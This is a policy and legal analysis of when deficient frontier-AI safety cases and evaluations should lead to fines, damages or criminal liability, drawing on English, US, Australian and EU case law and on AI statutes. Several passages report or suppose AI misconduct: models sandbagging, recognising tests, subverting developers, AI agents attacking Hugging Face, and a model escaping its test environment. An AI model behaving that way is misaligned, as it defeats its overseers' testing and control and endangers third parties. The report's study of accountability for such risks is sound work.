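# When deficient AI safety cases and evaluations should lead to liability

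## What are safety cases and evaluations, and how can they be deficient?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier AI. Before a company trains or releases such a system, someone has to decide that it is safe enough, and developers now tend to put their reasons in writing. In a safety case, the developer argues step by step, and with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Much of the evidence comes from evaluations, tests of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work.

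Safety cases and evaluations can be deficient because a developer skips a test, runs a weak one or describes the result dishonestly. There is no settled answer to how poor the work must be before a regulator should fine the developer, a court should award damages or a prosecutor should bring charges. Part of the difficulty is that the safety case was borrowed from other industries. The British nuclear industry formally adopted it in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to doubt that fixed design rules made companies examine the safety of a whole system. Serious interest in using them for frontier AI dates only from about 2024.

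### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: a claim about what the developer has achieved, an argument for the claim, the evidence supporting the argument, and the operating context in which they hold. The claim has to concern an outcome, such as the risk being below a stated level, so it isn't enough to claim that the developer ran the best available tests. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, so a developer with an unconvincing argument has not made its case, even if nobody can identify a particular danger.

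Their worked example is a language model that anyone with a free online account can use. The developer claims that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. It argues that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because its abilities fall short of a list of red lines developed with experts. The evidence includes the evaluation report, the experts' findings on where the red lines should be, a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weak points) and a forecast of how much more capable the model will become after release. The operating context covers who has access, what monitoring is running, and a margin for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools. Once the model's abilities exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

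Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be sound. No set of tests can directly measure a yearly probability of one in ten million, so the figure depends on the argument. A reader can accept every test result and still reject the conclusion because they think the red lines are in the wrong place.

A safety case also differs from a safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out which risks it tests for, at what levels it acts, and how. A framework applies to all of a company's frontier systems, while a safety case applies to one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. "High" means that a system could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it requires sufficient safeguards before release. "Critical" means that a system could open new routes to severe harm, and it requires sufficient safeguards during development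 too. A developer can follow such a framework fully and still lack a safety case, because it must also show why following the framework makes the risk acceptable. This matters for liability because a regulator who checks only whether a company followed its own framework has not checked whether the system was safe enough.

### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

The example above uses an inability argument, which is that the model is not capable enough to do serious harm. This is the simplest argument a developer can make, but it stops working as models improve. The developer can then argue that its safeguards keep a more capable model from doing serious harm. These safeguards can include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what it does, or running it in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment).

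The remaining option is to argue that the model can be trusted not to use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm. This is much harder to support. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that OpenAI engaged in November 2026 to assess its models, split part of the question into four claims, which thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The claims are that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developer's intentions, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that the model has not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. The fourth claim is needed because a clean record in tests and internal use is weak evidence unless an attempt would have been visible.

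In practice, developers combine these arguments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of the model's behaviour, and increasingly on that behaviour as the model gains wider access.

### Evaluations and elicitation

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three developers' policies, the research organisation METR, which tests AI models, found that all three provided for evaluations designed to bring out a model's full capabilities. Developers typically run these evaluations during training, before release and after release. Bringing out these capabilities is called elicitation, and it can include better prompts, access to tools, more attempts or extra training on the task.

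Elicitation matters because a low score may mean either that the model cannot do the task or that the tester did not get it to. An inability argument works only if the developer can rule out poor testing, and a company that wants to release a product has little commercial reason to push its testers hard. Models may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, or recognise a test and behave differently in it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that OpenAI has advised developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block progress.

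A thorough evaluation can also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained for long tasks and let a limited number of staff use. The staff ran into failures that the pre-release evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access, then built new tests from those failures. OpenAI concluded that an evaluation should match the kind and length of work that the model will do in real use.

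### How far developers use safety cases now

Feakins and colleagues note that the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases, and that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, started a research programme on them in 2024. OpenAI had a safety cases programme by 2025 or soon after. One of its leaders was Jasmine Wang, who wrote the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* with two other researchers, Korbak and Balesni, after the company dismissed all three in October 2026.

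OpenAI made the most detailed public commitment in September 2026, after its own AI agents had attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July. In August OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI wrote that the documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but it called that an "aspirational north star" and conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

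The guidelines cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it and monitoring it. They also set up internal checks, which 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to reply. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, holds a veto. Auditors get enough access to check the safety case's contents. If a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, undermines the case, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

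The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that fully adopting the guidelines would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but doubted that the result would be a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside the company or its release. OpenAI went further in November, when it wrote that it had introduced safety cases as a process and that a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to release.

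Feakins and colleagues make a more basic criticism of the AI literature as a whole. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case during design and maintain it until the system is retired. Much of the AI work, they argue, amounts to saying at release that the developer looked for problems and found none. Nobody would accept an aircraft just because the test planes had not crashed. The objection is fair, although safety cases have doubters in the older industries too. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even though most practitioners think they do, and that critics blame them for false assurance.

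### Five kinds of deficiency

A shortfall is the gap between the safety case or evaluation a developer produced and the one it should have produced. There are five kinds, and they raise different problems of proof.

- **Missing.** The developer trained or released a system without a safety case, or without a test it should have run. Nobody has to judge the quality of anything, so this is the easiest kind to prove, provided that the developer had a duty to do the work at all.

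- **Not followed.** The document exists and the staff departed from it. Suppose a company undertakes to halt a training run whenever nobody answers a priority alert, and then lets the run carry on. An investigator can set the promise beside the logs.

- **Inadequate.** The staff did everything they had undertaken to do, and it was not good enough. Feakins and colleagues give an example from a published template, in which evidence sits directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument to connect the two. Safety engineers call the worst cases "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided. Inadequacy is hard to judge because someone has to say what a competent developer would have done, and the field is too young to have much settled practice. The failures that OpenAI found in internal use show the difficulty.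 Its tests were inadequate in hindsight, but that does not settle whether a careful company would have designed better ones beforehand.

- **Outdated.** The case was adequate when the developer wrote it, and the facts then changed. The model gained new tools, its users found better prompts, or someone broke a safeguard. Engineers have a name for this as well, "shelf-ware". The argument in court would probably be about when the developer learned of the change, or should have.

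- **Misleading.** The contents are false, or true but selective, as when a developer reports the favourable runs of a test and leaves out the rest. Here the law can draw on long experience with fraud and deceptive statements, and what the developer knew becomes central.

One episode can involve several of these deficiencies in turn. For example, a weak test is only inadequate while the developer believes the test is sound, but the safety case becomes misleading once the developer knows the test is weak and keeps citing it to a regulator.

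### What can follow, and what has to be proved

The legal consequences can be ranked roughly by severity. The table shows the usual position in common-law countries such as England and the United States, though details vary by statute.

| Consequence | Who imposes it | Effect on the developer | Usual standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to correct | Regulator or court | Must redo the test or repair the safety case | Balance of probabilities, or the regulator's judgement subject to appeal |
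| Civil penalty | Regulator or court | Pays money to the state | Balance of probabilities |
| Damages | Civil court | Pays the people it harmed | Balance of probabilities |
| Order to stop | Court, sometimes a regulator | Halts training, release or use | Balance of probabilities; provisional evidence may do in an emergency |
| Criminal conviction | Criminal court | A fine and a criminal record; for individuals, possibly prison | Beyond reasonable doubt |

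The ladder is approximate because an order to stop is meant to prevent harm, so it can cost more than any fine without implying blame. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until it had guardrails approved by a third party. The federal government had already forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

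Proof on the balance of probabilities (or "preponderance of the evidence" in the US) means that a fact is more likely than not. Proof beyond reasonable doubt is far stricter, and courts generally decline to put a number on it. Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that a developer knew its key test was broken. A civil court can treat that knowledge as proved, but a criminal court has to acquit if the charge depends on it. More severe forms of liability also tend to require a worse grade of fault, such as gross negligence or recklessness, so a prosecutor often has to prove more, and to a higher standard.

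An engineer reviewing a safety case assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise, whereas a court normally assumes that the developer has done nothing wrong until the accuser proves it. An unconvincing safety case is therefore a good reason to withhold approval, but it does not by itself prove a breach of the law unless a statute makes it one or moves the burden of proof to the developer.

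Statutes also differ in what triggers liability. Some require harm, so a claimant must show that they suffered a loss and that the shortfall caused it, as is usual for damages. Others treat the shortfall itself as the breach, so a regulator can fine a company for failing to run a required test even if the model never hurt anyone. A draft federal bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress includes duties of the second kind, such as testing models and publishing safety plans. The bill's power to block a model, however, depends on a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note, observes that no incident the leading developers have disclosed has caused damage above $1 billion or widespread deaths. A rule that required harm on that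 scale would therefore not yet have applied. Liability for process failures can apply earlier, but it also gives companies a reason to polish documents, which can lead to safety that exists only on paper.

Probably no AI law yet requires a safety case by name. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, which *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its company-wide practices fit California's act and the European Union's code of practice, but the framework does not argue that a particular system is safe. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed requiring companies to show that they have adequate safeguards each time their models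 are about to pass a set capability threshold, which is close to a safety case in substance. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they did not specify how this requirement would be enforced.

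## When does the law treat a fault as gross or reckless?

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken, and it is usually enough for an award of damages. Heavier penalties tend to require gross negligence or recklessness. Conduct is grossly negligent when it falls very far below the expected standard. Recklessness depends mainly on awareness, because a reckless person knows of a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway. A developer whose staff were too careless to notice a danger can therefore be grossly negligent without being reckless.

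### The English tests

English law on gross negligence developed through cases about deaths. In *R v Adomako* (1994), a breathing tube came loose during an eye operation and the anaesthetist failed to notice that his patient had stopped breathing. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld his conviction for manslaughter. It held that the jury must decide whether, given the risk of death, his conduct was "so bad in all the circumstances" that it amounted to a crime. *Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, still treats *Adomako* as the leading case.

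*R v Broughton* (2020) gives a fuller version. Ceon Broughton's girlfriend died after taking a drug at a music festival, and the prosecution accused him of failing to get her medical help. The Court of Appeal held that a prosecutor has to prove six things:

1. The defendant owed the victim a duty of care.
2. The defendant negligently broke that duty.
3. At the time of the breach there was a serious and obvious risk of death.
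4. A reasonable person would have foreseen, at that time, that the breach created such a risk.
5. The breach caused the death or contributed to it significantly.
6. The circumstances were "truly exceptionally bad", and reprehensible enough to need a criminal sanction.

Much depends on what counts as an "obvious" risk. A risk is not obvious if it would have come to light only on further investigation, according to a note on the case by 2 Hare Court (2020), a set of barristers' chambers. This matters a great deal for evaluations, which exist to find such risks.

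The offence also requires a death. In *R v Misra* (2004), the Court of Appeal refused to extend it to risks of serious injury. Nobody at a developer could therefore commit this crime by releasing a model that emptied thousands of bank accounts, however carelessly the company had tested it.

The UK's *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* creates a separate offence for organisations. An organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care. A breach is gross if the conduct "falls far below what can reasonably be expected of the organisation in the circumstances". The penalty is a fine, and the court can also order the organisation to correct the failing and publicise its conviction.

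The Act gives jurors more help than Adomako did. They must consider whether the organisation broke any relevant health and safety legislation and, if so, how serious the failure was and how great a risk of death it posed. They may consider whether attitudes or accepted practices inside the organisation encouraged or tolerated the failure. They may also consider health and safety guidance, which the Act defines as guidance from an authority that enforces health and safety legislation. The UK's AI Security Institute does not enforce that legislation, so its advice on testing would not qualify, but jurors could still take the advice into account because the Act lets them weigh anything else they think relevant.

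### The tests in the United States, Australia and the European Union

Many American states have borrowed parts of their criminal law from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under the Code, a person is criminally negligent if they should be aware of "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and their failure to perceive it is a "gross deviation" from the care that a reasonable person would take. A person is reckless if they "consciously disregard" the same kind of risk and doing so is a gross deviation from proper conduct. The two grades of fault therefore require a similar degree of deviation and differ only in whether the person was aware of the risk.

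In civil cases, American courts can find a defendant reckless even if it was not actually aware of the risk. In *Safeco Insurance v. Burr* (2007), an insurer had not told new customers when their credit reports led to a higher price. The customers could claim certain damages only if the violation was wilful. The Supreme Court held that wilful violations include reckless ones, and it described recklessness as running a risk "either known or so obvious that it should be known".

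Safeco still won. The court thought the company had misread the statute, but that its reading was not "objectively unreasonable", because the wording was unclear and neither the appeal courts nor the regulator had given useful guidance. An AI developer facing a new statute could make the same argument about a phrase such as "adequate testing". The argument is weaker since *SuperValu* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that liability under a different statute, the False Claims Act, depends on what the defendant actually believed. Under that Act, a company that believed it was breaking the law cannot rely on a more favourable reading its lawyers found afterwards.

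California's Supreme Court described gross negligence in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) as a "want of even scant care" or "an extreme departure from the ordinary standard of conduct". It held that people cannot sign away their right to sue for future gross negligence, even where a waiver would bar a claim of ordinary negligence.

Australia's federal Criminal Code has the most general definition. Conduct is negligent if it involves "such a great falling short" of reasonable care, and "such a high risk" that a physical element of the offence exists or will exist, that it "merits criminal punishment". Other countries call this gross negligence. The relevant risk depends on what the particular offence prohibits, so it doesn't have to be a risk of death.

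The Court of Justice of the European Union defined "serious negligence" in *Intertanko* (2008), a case about a directive that required penalties for pollution from ships. The term means "a patent breach of the duty of care" by someone who should have and could have complied with that duty, in view of their "attributes, knowledge, abilities and individual situation". If the court used the same definition for AI, a developer with hundreds of safety researchers would have less excuse for a crude test than a small company would. A developer could also argue that it could not have complied because nobody yet knew how to carry out the required test.

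| Test | Where it applies | Must the defendant know of the risk? | What has to be at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adomako and Broughton | Individuals in England and Wales | No | Life, and the risk must be serious and obvious |
| 2007 Act | Organisations in the UK | No | Not defined, but a death must result |
| Model Penal Code, negligence | A model for US state criminal law | No | Whatever the offence prohibits |
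| Model Penal Code, recklessness | A model for US state criminal law | Yes | Whatever the offence prohibits |
| Safeco | Civil claims that a company wilfully broke the credit reporting statute | No, if the risk is obvious enough | Breaking the statute |
| Australian Criminal Code | Federal offences based on negligence | No | Whatever the offence prohibits |
| Intertanko | The EU directive on ship pollution | No | Pollution from ships |

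Under all of these tests, even a serious mistake isn't enough. They differ most in what the fault has to be about. In England, a grossly inadequate safety case is not a crime under either manslaughter test if it has not led to a death. An Australian legislature could use the existing definition of negligence to make it an offence to release a model on an inadequate safety case, even if no one has been hurt.

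### Is "gross" too vague for criminal law?

The Adomako test for manslaughter is arguably circular, because the jury convicts if the conduct was bad enough to be a crime, and the conduct is a crime if the jury thinks it was bad enough. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, discussed this criticism in *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996) and thought the offence might fail the standard of certainty that the European Convention on Human Rights requires.

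Two hospital doctors, Amit Misra and Rajeev Srivastava, relied on that criticism in *R v Misra*. Their patient, Sean Phillips, a healthy man of 31, had a knee operation and the wound became infected. Over two days his temperature and pulse rose while his blood pressure fell. The doctors did not recognise that he was seriously ill, and he died. Their lawyers argued that no one can obey a law whose content a jury decides afterwards, and that jurors, who give no reasons, were in effect deciding a question of law.

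The judges conceded that the objection would be compelling if jurors could define the offence for themselves. They answered that a jury decides a question of fact, which is how far the defendant fell below the proper standard. When directing jurors, judges mention crime to stop them from convicting for the ordinary negligence that leads to damages. The jury answers a single question, whether the behaviour was "grossly negligent and consequently criminal", rather than deciding first whether the negligence was gross and then whether it was a crime.

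The Court of Appeal also distinguished an uncertain offence from an uncertain verdict. A doctor can find out in advance that grossly negligent treatment is manslaughter if it exposes a patient to a risk of death and the patient dies as a result. Nobody can tell the doctor how a jury will decide a particular case, but the same is true when a jury must decide whether someone was dishonest or drove dangerously. The law requires "sufficient rather than absolute certainty". American judges have long taken a similar view. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), Justice Holmes observed that a man's fate often depends on his "estimating rightly" a matter of degree.

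This is a good answer to the claim that the offence has no definite ingredients, but it does not entirely remove the circularity. A juror who asks how bad the conduct must be is still told "bad enough to be a crime", along with phrases such as "truly exceptionally bad". The 2007 Act is better drafted in this respect, because "falls far below" describes how far the conduct falls short without mentioning crime. Australia's statutory test, "merits criminal punishment", has the same circularity.

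For AI developers, the greater uncertainty is what standard the jury would measure their conduct against. The expert witnesses in *Misra* were confident about the standard for doctors. One would have considered failing a third- or fourth-year medical student who missed the infection. Another thought that the care "did not even begin to approach the standard to be expected". Such confident agreement would be hard to find about how much elicitation a test for cyberattack skills needs. The role of professional custom is discussed separately later in this report.

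Courts can still apply the term "gross" where the expected conduct is clear. A developer that promised to run a test and never did, or that cited a test it knew to be broken, has fallen short of a standard that any juror can understand. Close disputes about how to design an evaluation are poorly suited to a criminal trial, at least until evaluators agree on more.

### The developer that never tested

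In February 2012, Honey Rose, an optometrist at a branch of Boots in Ipswich, gave a routine eye test to seven-year-old Vincent Barker. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Honey Maria Rose v R* (2017), usually cited as *R v Rose*, records that she had a statutory duty to examine the inside of his eyes. Photographs a colleague had taken that morning showed swelling of the optic nerve, and any competent optometrist who saw it would have referred him urgently to a hospital. Rose recorded no concerns. Vincent died five months later from a build-up of fluid in his brain that surgeons could have treated.

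A jury convicted Rose of manslaughter, and the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2017. AOP's *Appeal court quashes conviction of optometrist Honey Rose* (2017), from the optometrists' association, reported that the court accepted she had committed a serious breach of duty. But Vincent had shown few signs of illness, and a reasonable optometrist who knew only what Rose knew would not have foreseen an obvious risk of death. The trial judge had let the jury consider what Rose would have known if she had examined him properly. The appeal judges held that this was wrong, because a court must judge the risk "objectively and prospectively as at the moment of breach, not but for the breach".

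Ian Stern, Rose's own barrister, quotes the Court of Appeal's reasoning in Stern (2017), a note on the case. The court reasoned that the prosecution's view would have undermined the test of foreseeability, which requires a serious and obvious risk of death at the time of the breach. It would also have made people in other professions guilty of manslaughter for "negligent omissions to carry out routine eye, blood and other tests" whenever a test would have revealed a fatal condition. AOP's *Acquittal stands for Honey Rose* (2017) reports that the Court of Appeal refused the prosecution's request to take the case to the Supreme Court.

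In *Misra*, as in Rose's case, there were unread results on a computer. Phillips's blood tests, which showed kidney damage and possible infection, were available to his doctors from 9.47 on the Saturday evening. Vincent's photographs were on the shop's system. The doctors were still guilty because anyone who looked at Phillips's charts could see that he was very ill. Rose went free because her patient seemed well. Someone who negligently fails to look can therefore end up safer than someone who looks and then reacts badly. Mullock (2018) calls this problem "negligent ignorance" in the title of her paper, *Gross Negligence (Medical) Manslaughter and the Puzzling Implications of Negligent Ignorance*.

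The rule also applies outside medicine. 2 Hare Court (2017) notes that English law makes no distinction between medical manslaughter and manslaughter in a health and safety setting. Suppose a developer releases a model without testing whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. A user makes one with the model's help, and people die. To convict the head of the evaluation team, a prosecutor must prove that the danger would have been obvious to a reasonable person who knew what the head of the team knew on the day of release. Proving that a proper test would have revealed the danger is not enough. If nothing known that day made the danger obvious, failing to test may be a serious breach of duty and still not be manslaughter.

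But leading developers will rarely be as ignorant as Rose was. Most children who come in for an eye test are not dying, whereas a company developing a frontier model has usually already tested its predecessor. If the predecessor came close to a dangerous threshold and the new model is much more capable, the company has a warning before it tests the new one. Many developers have also published safety frameworks that describe the harms they expect more capable models to make possible, and a prosecutor would quote these frameworks.

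The Court of Appeal's decision in *Winterton v R* (2018) shows how such warnings limit the effect of *Rose*. Andrew Winterton managed a building site where contractors dug a trench about two metres deep with vertical, unsupported sides in loose ground. It collapsed and killed a labourer. Winterton said he had never seen the trench in that state and argued that, after *Rose*, a jury could not convict him for what he ought to have known. The court disagreed because he visited the site every day, the trench was bound to collapse, and he would have needed no special inspection to find the danger. It was therefore enough that he should have known about it.

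Earlier incidents can also make a risk obvious. In *Hongchi Xiao v R* (2026), the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a man who ran workshops on a slapping and stretching therapy that he promoted as an alternative to medicine. Danielle Carr-Gomm, a diabetic, stopped taking her insulin at a workshop in October 2016, fell ill and died. Xiao had seen her become seriously ill in the same way at a workshop that July, and a six-year-old diabetic had died after one of his workshops in 2015. Similarly, a developer whose last model broke out of its test environment would find it hard to argue that the next escape was unforeseeable.

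Carr-Gomm had signed a waiver, but the court pointed out that English law does not let anyone exclude liability for a death they cause by negligence. Terms of use that tell customers to rely on a chatbot at their own risk would not be a defence either.

Even so, a warning falls well short of an obvious risk of death. In *R v Rudling* (2016), a case about a family doctor, the Court of Appeal held that a risk is not obvious merely because an examination might reveal something life-threatening. A developer that releases a model without checking it, despite thinking there is perhaps a one in ten chance that it has dangerous capabilities, behaves very badly by the standards of safety engineering. But it is doubtful that the risk is also "clear and unambiguous".

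The prosecution must also show that the obvious risk, the breach and the chance of saving the victim all existed at the same moment. An expert in *Broughton* thought medical help at 9.10 pm would have given the victim a 90% chance of survival. According to 2 Hare Court, the Court of Appeal held that this left a "realistic possibility that she would not have lived", and quashed the conviction.

As reports of misuse build up after a model's release, the danger becomes easier to foresee, but it becomes harder to prove that withdrawing the model at that point would have saved a particular life. This is hardest to prove if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), because other people can keep their copies. The prosecution then has to rely on the decision to release the model, which the developer made when it knew least about the danger.

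### Wilful blindness and duties to test

American courts treat wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. The Supreme Court set out its two requirements in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact".

The facts of the case resemble what people worry about with outside audits of AI models. A subsidiary of Global-Tech bought a deep fryer made by SEB, copied everything except the cosmetic features, and hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents. It did not tell the lawyer that it had copied SEB's design, and the lawyer found no problem. The Supreme Court held that a jury could conclude that the company had blinded itself to the patent.

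A developer would be in a similar position if it strongly suspected that its model could help with cyberattacks, and then withheld the version without safeguards from an outside evaluator it had hired, or cancelled a test after an early run gave alarming results. Staff emails could show both the suspicion and the reason for the decision. English judges accept a similar idea. In *Winterton*, the Court of Appeal noted that the jury could have found "wilful blindness" to the state of the trench.

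Wilful blindness does not cover a developer that never thought about the danger. It also does not cover one whose staff thought the danger was possible but unlikely, because *Global-Tech* requires a belief that it was highly probable. The court said explicitly that recklessness and negligence are not enough. The doctrine therefore misses complacent developers, who are probably more common than the cynical ones it catches.

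*Rose* shows that breaching a statutory duty to test is not enough for manslaughter. Parliament had required optometrists to examine the inside of the eye, and Rose failed to do so. The duty made her failure a breach, but it did not make the risk of death any more obvious. To deal with a developer that never tests, a legislature has to make the failure to test an offence in itself. In *Winterton*, for example, the jury convicted the defendant of manslaughter and also of offences under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which don't depend on anyone having died.

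A duty to test could matter more in a prosecution of the company. The 2007 Act does not list an obvious risk of death among the elements of corporate manslaughter. If the duty to test counted as health and safety legislation, jurors would have to consider the company's breach of it in deciding whether its conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of it. A prosecutor could argue that releasing a powerful model with no testing at all falls that far below, even if no individual employee foresaw a death. A court might well require some degree of foreseeability, however, because the duty of care comes from the ordinary law of negligence.

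Failing to test a model gives a developer little protection in a civil claim. A claimant can argue that a reasonable developer would have tested the model, found the danger and acted on it. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an American asbestos case, the appeal court went further and held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product and has a duty to test it. A developer that escapes a manslaughter charge because it didn't test its model could still have to pay damages for the same omission.

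The Model Penal Code falls between these positions. It judges a failure to perceive a risk in light of the circumstances "known to" the defendant, so an American defence lawyer could make an argument similar to *Rose*. But the Code has no rule excluding risks that an investigation would have revealed, and a jury could find that releasing an untested model was itself a gross deviation from reasonable care.

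### Whose fault counts as the company's?

A company acts and knows things only through people, so the law needs a rule for deciding whose conduct and knowledge count as the company's. This is harder in large organisations, where the person who knows about a defect may not be the one who makes the decision. The problem arose on a small scale in the Court of Appeal case *Mohammed Abdul Kuddus v The Queen* (2019). A customer died after ordering a meal through a website. She had mentioned her allergies in the order, but there was no evidence that the takeaway's owner ever received the message. Crimeline's *Mohammed Kuddas [2019] EWCA Crim 837*, a case summary, explains that the directions at his trial treated telling the business as sufficient, whatever he knew personally. The court quashed his conviction but rejected his separate argument about the duty of care.

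A frontier developer could easily have the same problem. An engineer might find out that a key biological test is broken, while the manager in charge of the release assumes it works and the chief executive reads a summary that doesn't mention the fault. No single person would both know about the fault and have the authority to stop the release.

US federal law makes this a relatively easy case for prosecutors. Under respondeat superior, a company is criminally liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs, if they act at least partly for its benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). The employee can be junior, and the company can be guilty even if it had forbidden the conduct. If the engineer knowingly approved the broken test to keep the release on schedule, the law attributes that fault to the company.

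If the engineer did nothing wrong, a prosecutor could try to combine what different employees knew. A federal appeal court allowed this in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), but other courts have been reluctant to find a guilty intention by combining the states of mind of several innocent people. State law can also be narrower. For many serious offences, the Model Penal Code requires that the board or a senior manager authorised the conduct or recklessly tolerated it.

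English law started with a much stricter rule. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that a company normally commits a crime requiring fault only through the people who are its "directing mind and will", and that a shop manager was not one of them. This made large companies hard to convict of such crimes. After seven people died in a rail crash at Southall in 1997, the manslaughter case against the train operator failed because the prosecution could not prove the guilt of an identified individual. The company paid a £1.5 million fine for a health and safety offence that the judge called "a serious fault of senior management", according to the later appeal judgment (available on BAILII).

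The UK Parliament responded with the 2007 Act, which does not require any individual to be guilty. The way senior management organised the company's activities must be a "substantial element" in the breach. Senior management includes anyone who plays a significant role in managing a substantial part of the organisation, so a head of safety who can veto a release would probably qualify. In the example of the broken test, the prosecution could argue that senior managers had set up a process in which bad news did not reach them. The company could answer that the fault lay with one engineer who ignored a sensible reporting procedure.

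For other crimes, England has moved to a senior manager test. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company is guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud, if a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A company could therefore be guilty if a senior manager knowingly falsified a safety case to win investment. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, included a clause extending the test to all criminal offences. The extension would apply only to conduct that took place after it came into force.

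The senior manager test helps only if one manager committed the whole offence. It would not reach the company in the example, where neither the manager nor the chief executive knew of the defect. Australia's Criminal Code addresses that situation by letting a court find a company negligent based on its conduct "as a whole". The court can add together what any number of employees did, even if none of them was individually negligent. Evidence of negligence can include inadequate supervision or a failure to provide adequate systems for conveying information to the people who need it. This approach fits safety cases best, because many people contribute to a safety case and few of them see all of it.

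American law can also hold individual executives criminally liable for their company's violations. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a drug company that had shipped mislabelled and adulterated products. There was no proof that he knew about the shipments, but the court found it enough that he stood "in responsible relation to a public danger". *United States v. Park* (1975) applied the rule to the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, after inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses. Park said he had delegated the problem to people he trusted. The court held that an executive is guilty if he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, unless he was powerless to act.

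Park was fined only $250, but in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two executives of an egg producer whose eggs had caused a salmonella outbreak. They had pleaded guilty without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

Under such a rule the chief executive in the example could not rely on the misleading summary alone. But the courts developed the responsible-officer doctrine for food and drug law, where Congress had created offences that need no proof of fault. A prosecutor could use it against an AI executive over an inadequate safety case only if a criminal statute placed a similarly strict duty on developers. English health and safety law is less severe, since an officer is guilty only if the company's offence is attributable to their consent, connivance or neglect. One of the sections under which the jury convicted Winterton uses this test.

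## What shortfalls do the AI laws in force punish?

The general law of fault mostly applies only after someone has been hurt. To penalise a poor safety case before then, a legislature has to create a duty and set a penalty for breaching it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have done this for frontier AI, although New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

The American laws mainly punish a developer that publishes nothing, departs from its own published plan or makes false statements. They seldom allow anyone to challenge whether the plan was good enough. European law does allow this, but what counts as good enough is still untested.

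### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), signed in September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties, and all the penalties for breaking them, apply only to "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

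A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using a model inside the company. Before or when it releases a model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months, and report any critical safety incident to that office within 15 days.

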